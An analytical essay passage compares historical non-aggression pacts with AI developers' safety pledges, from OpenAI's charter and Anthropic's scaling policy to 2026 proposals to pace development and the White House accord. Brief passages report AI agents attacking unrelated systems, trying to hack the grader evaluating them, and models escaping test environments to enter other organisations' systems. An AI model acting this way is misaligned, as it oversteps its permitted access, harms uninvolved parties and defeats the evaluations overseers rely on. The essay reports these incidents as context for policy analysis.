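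Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, followed pairs of states between 1816 and 2001, but only while the two had a security treaty with each other, which could be a full alliance or just a promise not to attack. Of 3,695 such periods, 135 (fewer than 4 per cent) ended with both states using force against each other. They gave each pair a point for each of three promises in its treaties: not to use force, not to help each other's enemies, and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

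Each additional promise was associated with a 37 per cent lower risk of fighting in any given year, and all three together with a 75 per cent lower risk. For a pair of states that would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance of fighting that year, one promise would mean a 0.63 per cent chance and three would mean 0.25 per cent. A shared border mattered more, making fighting almost seven times as likely.

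These figures compare treaties with more and fewer promises, so they don't show how states with a pact fare against states with no treaty at all. The study also recorded a failure only when both sides used force. In June 1940 the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, with which it had a non-aggression pact. Estonia gave in without a war, so the pact would probably not count as a failure under that rule.

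In *Team of former rivals*, Lupu and Poast (2016) asked why states sign non-aggression pacts, not whether they keep them. They argue that states use many pacts to announce the end of a rivalry. Two former rivals may know that they are now unlikely to fight, but other governments and foreign investors can't be sure, and a public pact reassures them. The study covered 137 pacts from 1900 to 2001, 14 of which had more than two members. To include these larger pacts, they treated each group of states as a single case and compared the groups that signed with a sample of 10,531 groups that did not. For each group, they calculated the share of pairs that had ended a rivalry in the previous ten years. In a group of three states with one such pair, the share is one third.

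A group in which every pair had recently ended a rivalry was more than five times as likely to sign a pact as a group in which no pair had, but such groups were rare. According to *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, the average share of pairs that had recently ended a rivalry was 0.037 in groups that signed and 0.007 in groups that did not. A two-member group has only one pair, so its share is either 0 or 1, and at most about five of the 123 two-member pacts can have followed a recently ended rivalry. The theory may be right about those few, but most pacts must have had another origin, including the German–Polish declaration, since the two countries had not ended their rivalry in 1934.

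*Aid for Non-aggression* (Williams, 2025) tested whether outsiders believe such announcements, using data from 1991 to 2014 on 30 countries that give foreign aid and about 150 that receive it. Third countries traded more with the two parties to a non-aggression pledge, and foreign investors put more money into the poorer one. Both effects depended on how much aid the richer party was giving, so the pledge alone seems to have persuaded few people. But donors and recipients are seldom military rivals, so the study is better evidence of how outsiders judge a pledge by itself than of whether rivals keep one.

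Other researchers have found no benefit. Lanoszka cites a 2007 study by Brett Ashley Leeds and Mattes in which pacts did not reduce conflict, and two older studies that linked them to more of it. He attributes much of the disagreement to poor classification of pacts. Lupu and Poast's 137 pacts include 15 peace treaties or attempted ceasefires and many friendship treaties, such as one between Belarus and Kazakhstan after the Soviet Union broke up. These were often between new states with no recent history of rivalry, so the peace between them is weak evidence that pacts work.

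Only 29 of the 137 agreements have "non-aggression" in their names, and governments concluded 22 of those between 1925 and 1941. Their record is much worse. Germany signed six, and within six years of signing it had invaded the territory of every partner except Turkey. The five were Poland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia and the Soviet Union. Germany reached Estonia and Latvia in 1941, after the Soviet Union had annexed them. The Soviet Union signed twelve, and between September 1939 and August 1941 it sent troops into six partner countries: Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Iran.

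This record does not show that the pacts were useless, because the Second World War also spread to countries that had none. Scandinavia offers a rough comparison. In the spring of 1939 Germany offered non-aggression pacts to several Nordic countries. Denmark accepted, while Norway and Sweden declined. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on the same day in April 1940 and never invaded Sweden. Signing made no visible difference. Germany wanted Norway's coast and needed Danish airfields to reach it, but it could get what it wanted from Sweden, mainly iron ore, through trade.

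### Whether states promise only what they already intend

Even if states with pacts fight less, the pacts may not be the reason. Governments choose which promises to make, and they may prefer those they would have kept anyway (the selection problem).

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school orchestras to show why a high rate of compliance can be misleading. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The number of mistakes is about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

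Downs and colleagues argue that states usually comply with treaties, even when nobody enforces them, because most treaties require only modest changes in behaviour. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement matters little. They define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In one of their examples, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. They can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent if each threatens to stop cooperating for two periods after a breach, but even a threat to stop forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

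A non-aggression pact can come to require more restraint while its text stays the same, as the 1934 declaration did for Germany. A pact may therefore hold in its early years because neither side wants to attack. The effect that Mattes and Vonnahme found weakens as a pact ages, perhaps because audience costs fade or because the circumstances that made both sides willing to sign have passed.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein examined the selection problem statistically, using an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had earlier found that governments that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. When von Stein allowed for the unobserved conditions that led governments to accept it, the promise itself seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same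 year that governments that had accepted the rule still behaved differently from closely matched governments that had not. Although the dispute concerns payments rather than war, the same doubt arises whenever a government or company promises something it may have planned to do anyway.

Selection can also make pacts look worse than they are. States that fear a war with each other have the most reason to sign, so a pact may reduce the danger and still leave its members more likely to fight than an average pair. Long and colleagues found that treaties setting up a permanent commission to arbitrate disputes were associated with more than three times the risk of fighting. They suggest that governments may create such bodies because they are desperate to contain a quarrel, which is more plausible than arbitrators causing wars. But if selection can explain this result, it may also explain why non-aggression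 promises were associated with less fighting. That association remained after Long and colleagues corrected for some states being more likely than others to form alliances, but they had no method to correct for why states chose one kind of treaty over another.

Signing a pact can matter even if a government already intends to keep the peace. Lupu and Poast argue that others can learn something new from it. Signing can also make the consequences worse if the government later changes its mind. Long and colleagues point out that if pacts had no consequences, every state would sign them and break them freely. But some governments, including Norway and Sweden, have turned pacts down.

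The reply is strongest for governments that expect to need other countries' trust, and much weaker for those that signed most of the pacts before the Second World War. Lanoszka argues that Germany and the Soviet Union used the pacts to look more peaceful than they were and to keep possible enemies from combining. Their signatures were therefore weak evidence of their intentions. Breaking a pact sometimes had consequences. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, but the Soviet Union fought on and took about a tenth of Finland's territory the following March.

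### Four pacts compared

| Pact | Signed | Term | Circumstances | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet–Finnish | January 1932 | 3 years, later extended to the end of 1945 | The Soviet Union feared Japan and wanted quiet in the west | The Soviet Union renounced it on 28 November 1939 and attacked two days later |
| Soviet–Polish | July 1932 | 3 years, later extended to the end of 1945 | The same Soviet fear; Poland wanted good relations with both neighbours | Soviet invasion, 17 September 1939 |
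| German–Soviet | August 1939 | 10 years | Germany was about to attack Poland and wanted to avoid a war on two fronts | German invasion, 22 June 1941 |
| Soviet–Japanese | April 1941 | 5 years | The Soviet Union feared Germany; Japan was turning towards South-East Asia | The Soviet Union gave notice in April 1945 and attacked on 9 August |

The Soviet Union's 1932 pacts with Poland and Finland lasted longest, more than seven years each, and then failed within eleven weeks of each other. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had brought its army to the Soviet border, and Stalin responded by sending troops east and signing non-aggression pacts in the west. He had reason to be cautious in Europe until August 1939, when a secret protocol to the German–Soviet pact placed eastern Poland and Finland in the Soviet sphere. He could then break his pacts with both countries without expecting Germany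 to resist.

The Soviet government still wanted a legal excuse each time. On 17 September it told the Polish ambassador in Moscow, Wacław Grzybowski, that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that its treaties with Poland were therefore no longer valid. Grzybowski refused to accept the note, and the Polish government was still in Poland that morning. The excuse was especially poor because a convention both countries had signed in London in 1933 defined invasion as aggression, even without a declaration of war, and ruled out a country's internal condition as a justification. In November the Soviet Union accused Finland of shelling the village of Mainila, which Soviet guns had shelled, and rejected a Finnish proposal for a joint inquiry.

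The German–Soviet pact had the longest original term of the four but ended soonest, after 22 months. While it held, Germany defeated Poland and France, and the Soviet Union supplied the German war economy with grain and oil. In December 1940, when France was out of the war and Britain had no army on the continent, Hitler ordered preparations to invade the Soviet Union.

The Soviet–Japanese agreement was formally a neutrality pact, but it also committed each side to peaceful relations and respect for the other's territory. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Yōsuke Matsuoka, the Japanese foreign minister who had signed the pact ten weeks earlier, urged his government to break it and join the attack. On 2 July Japan's leaders decided to prepare in secret and intervene if the war went well for Germany. The army increased its forces in Manchuria to about 700,000 men. In August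 it gave up the idea of attacking that year because Soviet resistance had not collapsed and Japan would soon need its forces further south, so the pact does not seem to have been what held Japan back.

For the next four years both countries were fighting elsewhere, Japan against China and the United States, and the Soviet Union against Germany. They kept the peace with each other even when this worked against their allies. Japan let Soviet ships carry American supplies to Vladivostok, although much of this cargo helped the Soviet Union fight Germany, Japan's ally. The Soviet Union refused to let American bombers use its bases and interned crews that landed on its territory. The pact may have helped by giving both governments an agreed rule to cite when their allies pressed them for more support.

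Stalin promised at Yalta in February 1945 to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. On 5 April his government lawfully gave notice that it would not renew its pact with Japan. The pact still had a year to run, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded this when the Japanese ambassador pressed him. The Soviet Union attacked on 9 August, three months after the German surrender and about eight months before the pact expired.

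In all four cases, the pact lasted while the side that later broke it had a more urgent enemy or feared what a third country would do, and it failed soon after that restraint weakened. The promised length made no difference. Two other pacts of 1939 held. Colombia and Venezuela settled their land border in 1941. Spain and Portugal's pact lasted into the 1970s, and neither country seriously tried to take the other's land. Pacts seem to last longer when neither side has both a strong reason to attack and a good opportunity.

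These cases support that conclusion only weakly. The Soviet Union was a party to all four pacts in the table, so they partly reflect the judgment of one man, Stalin. Two of the failures had the same immediate cause, and all four pacts belong to the same war. After a pact has failed, it is also easy to find something that had kept the country that broke it busy until then. Much better evidence would come from pacts that one side kept even though it could have broken them safely and profitably, but none of these four fits that description.

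## What AI developers promised before mid-2026 and what they kept

Between 2018 and mid-2026, AI developers made several promises that could have obliged them to hold back, but no company announced that it had paused training because of them. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI first. By 2026 several developers had policies that allowed them to take fewer precautions if a careless rival was close to them or ahead.

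### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

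The charter did not say who would decide whether a rival met this description, so OpenAI would have to judge its own competitors. It could avoid the duty by concluding that a rival was not careful enough or not close enough to building AGI. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and had no procedure for changing the promise. OpenAI still used the clause to reassure the public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause and a cap on investors' returns among the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives.

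On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not mention stepping aside, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so.

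That slightly overstates what the documents show. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause in it. But that month OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, yet he neither withdrew the clause nor explained why the new principles omit it. OpenAI has not renounced the promise, but no rival could sensibly rely on it.

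### The request for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

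The letter was a request, and no major lab accepted it. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail, so it is not evidence of restraint.

The pause would also have held some labs back much more than others. OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4 while its rivals caught up. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. It did not yet have a model, so, like Germany in 1934, it would have given up only something it could not yet do.

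### The White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained the first major set of promises to a government. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments, none of which required a company to slow down. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing reports on what models can do.

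The first seven signatories made these promises only for models more powerful than any then released, and the next eight made them for models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the promises.

The White House did not set up any way to check compliance, so Wang and colleagues checked it themselves. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, two team members separately scored the indicators using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

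The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cutoff, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

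A company may score low without breaking its promise, because it may protect its models well but keep the details secret. A high score is also weak evidence that the promise changed anything. All the companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. Companies that made no audio or images automatically met the indicators on labelling them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes it hard to tell whether treaties change what states do.

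### The Seoul commitments

Companies made stronger promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among them. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

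Read literally, this is a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so it can weaken the promise by raising a threshold or leaving it vague.

The signatories also had to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they would manage severe risks. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. This is the clearest breach of any of these pledges, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

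In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a policy version it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have scored much higher using known methods.

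These grades measure what companies promised, not what they did. Compliance is hard to check partly because the promises are vague. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" in their promises to pause, which left the decision to their discretion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades such commitments directly has to rely heavily on interpretation. It suggests that companies first translate their commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can test.

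### Permission to do less when a rival does

OpenAI added a different kind of clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

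OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met. An internal safety group advises its leaders, who make the decision, though a committee of the board can reverse it. OpenAI can also revise the framework.

Other developers have similar provisions. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has defended this approach, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

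One company's lower standards could give others a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective limits this risk, because two companies with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other. But both could still lower their standards to just above those of the least careful developer, so that developer would in effect set the standard for everyone.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

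Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it more strongly against misuse and theft.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the required safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic tested its own models, and under later versions its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the final decision. The company always reserved the right to revise the policy.

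The promise also had an exception that widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

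The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made these protections so hard to get around without something like it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) explains that the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that a public goal backed by the company's leaders got them to cooperate. This is some of the best available evidence that a developer's pledge has bound it in practice, although Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president. But Anthropic never had to choose between the pledge and its place in the race, so the evidence shows only that the pledge led it to add safeguards that did not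 require giving up that place.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer requires the company to pause whenever it cannot keep its own risks acceptably low. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals.

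Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that two of its expectations had proved wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had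 also moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness.

The next levels of safeguards would have been far more demanding. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once those thresholds were reached. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work about as severely.

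Karnofsky also argues that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to pause can make a company a less reliable judge of its own models, which is a good reason not to let it be the only judge.

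Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise when keeping it was likely to require a large sacrifice soon, as the theory of commitment problems would predict. Germany broke its word in 1939 because it had become strong enough to gain by doing so, whereas Anthropic feared falling behind if it kept its promise. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A firm with such rivals has little reason to stop first, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

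### What the critics say

Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the site's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger now says that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

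Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because they believed the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now begins with weaker ones and must strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because Anthropic would have given up a great deal by pausing. A report that the risk is too high would attract less attention if Anthropic released the model anyway.

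The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic can argue that it still sets its own thresholds, but its Seoul promise not to develop a model above them did not depend on what rivals did.

### The three scenarios of July 2026

The duties that remain are mostly competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only if rivals are behind or are taking comparable precautions. They are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

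| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
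| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic judges whether each scenario applies, but warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high, and neither of the first two scenarios applies until it is met. Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seem likely to accelerate further.

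In the first scenario, the duty to delay can end while the danger remains. If Anthropic is six months ahead and stops, a rival may catch up in about that time. Anthropic could then continue even if it had no strong argument that its model was safe. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model does much the same without a promise, taking as many precautions as its lead allows. The commitment therefore adds something only if Anthropic would otherwise have used its lead to make a profit or get further ahead.

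The second scenario fits an assurance game, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one careless company removes the duty.

The scenarios do not cover the case that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although the pressure to race is strongest then. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, which gives some indication of its intentions but does not oblige it to do anything.

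### How easily each promise can end

The 1934 declaration gave neither country a way to withdraw for ten years, but Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It amended the policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Most of the changes were minor, but one gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

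The strict rule of 1934 did not stop Germany, so a strict rule alone would not stop a company either. But Germany's announcement gave Poland four months' warning, whereas Anthropic could drop a duty and stop complying with it the same day. A notice period would give employees, governments and other developers time to respond. It could set a developer back in a fast race, which is also why it would make the developer's promise more believable.

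### Whether open revision is more honest

Williams and Freund defend the revision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it thought would leave AI development to less careful companies. It could have kept the promise and used the exception later, but then it would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, as it did. They prefer the third option. Mowshowitz, a much harsher critic, agrees that breaking a commitment openly now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

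The defence is convincing on honesty. Governments that assumed Anthropic would stop on its own now know that it might not, and can plan for that. Karnofsky agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies". As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic also gave its real reasons, whereas Germany in 1939 falsely accused Poland of a breach.

But people can rely on a promise, and being honest about breaking it does not restore what they lost by relying on it. If Anthropic thought in 2023 that it could pause only when rivals were careful too, it could have said so as plainly then as it did in 2026. It would have received less credit for such a qualified promise but would have had less to retract later.

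The revision has made Anthropic's new promises harder to believe, including its promise to delay while it is in the lead. Only actions that involve sacrifice are likely to change that. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a serious sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

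## The developers' proposals to slow down together in 2026

Between June and December 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that developers slow down together. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone because its rivals might not stop, and a joint slowdown would address that concern. But by early December the developers had not agreed on any limit to the speed of their work. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it concerns safety controls and has no provision for slowing down.

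### From a verified pause to pacing

In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research institute, published an essay on a verified pause, in which others could check that developers had stopped. A petition by AI workers followed in July. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An alien mind*. Amodei soon cited it when he wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors.

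On 12 September, Amodei made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. The first of his two reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

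His second reason was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

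The forecast is Amodei's own judgment, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the dates. But if he is right, there is little time to negotiate. Almost three months passed between his essay and early December, which is between a quarter and a half of the time he gave.

Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to align their models, or make them behave as intended, and that outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could barely deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now that models do show such behaviour, he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could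 greatly reduce the danger.

This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms avoid disaster by keeping pace with safety research. But it is harder to tell whether a developer has broken a promise to pace than a promise to pause. If a developer has promised to stop training and a rival finds it training a larger model, the breach is clear. A developer that has promised only to pace may keep training, so its rivals have to decide whether it is going too fast. In the repeated-promise model, that uncertainty makes the promise harder to sustain, as a longer delay in detecting a breach would.

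Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

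Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. In November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The promise is definite, but Anthropic could keep it in full and still develop models as fast as before, because the limits on speed belong to the second step. That step needs rivals' agreement and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, government support.

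### Endorsements from rivals and objections from Trump

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down, so the heads of three leading American developers had now spoken in favour of it. If the race is an assurance game, such statements can help.

The endorsements did not commit OpenAI or xAI to anything. Musk had supported a pause in 2023 but went on to build up xAI, and OpenAI had a reason to look careful after the summer's incident, whatever its plans.

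President Trump opposed new rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His position probably mattered more than the endorsements. Amodei's second step depends partly on the government and his third entirely, so Trump's opposition left only the first step fully within the companies' power.

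### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House, and they signed the accord. The six signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI
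- Elon Musk for xAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs the chips that many developers use

In the accord's title, "super intelligence" means AI in general. This is Trump's preferred name for it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, not only some future system far more capable than people.

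It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. The text says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
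2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Earlier incidents prompted the passage on hacking. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their intended environment.

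The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says laws or regulations might eventually be appropriate, but the signatories didn't wait for these before accepting the measures.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it does not create legally binding rules, and Mascellino notes that it adds no regulatory requirements. Kanchwala, Mascellino and Basu mention no fixed term, exit procedure or penalty. The external auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. Mascellino describes no duty to share them with the government or the other signatories, so a company could fail an audit without its rivals learning of it.

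The accord is almost the reverse of the 1934 declaration, since it provides for some inspection but creates no legal duty. It is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it commits the signatories to little that they would not do anyway. Several already monitored their models and had published safety frameworks. The accounts of the accord contain nothing like the Seoul promise not to develop a model if its risks are too high. The accord may still require real changes at companies that had no outside auditor or no independent board committee for safety.

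Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, which overstates the similarity. An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously and sees models during training, while an auditor who came once a year to assess the controls would apparently satisfy the accord.

The people involved disagree about whether more should follow. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as calling the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Pichai as calling the moment "historic and consequential". Amodei also told reporters that it was only a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu takes this to mean that he thought nothing more was needed. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues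 that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### The hotline between the United States and China

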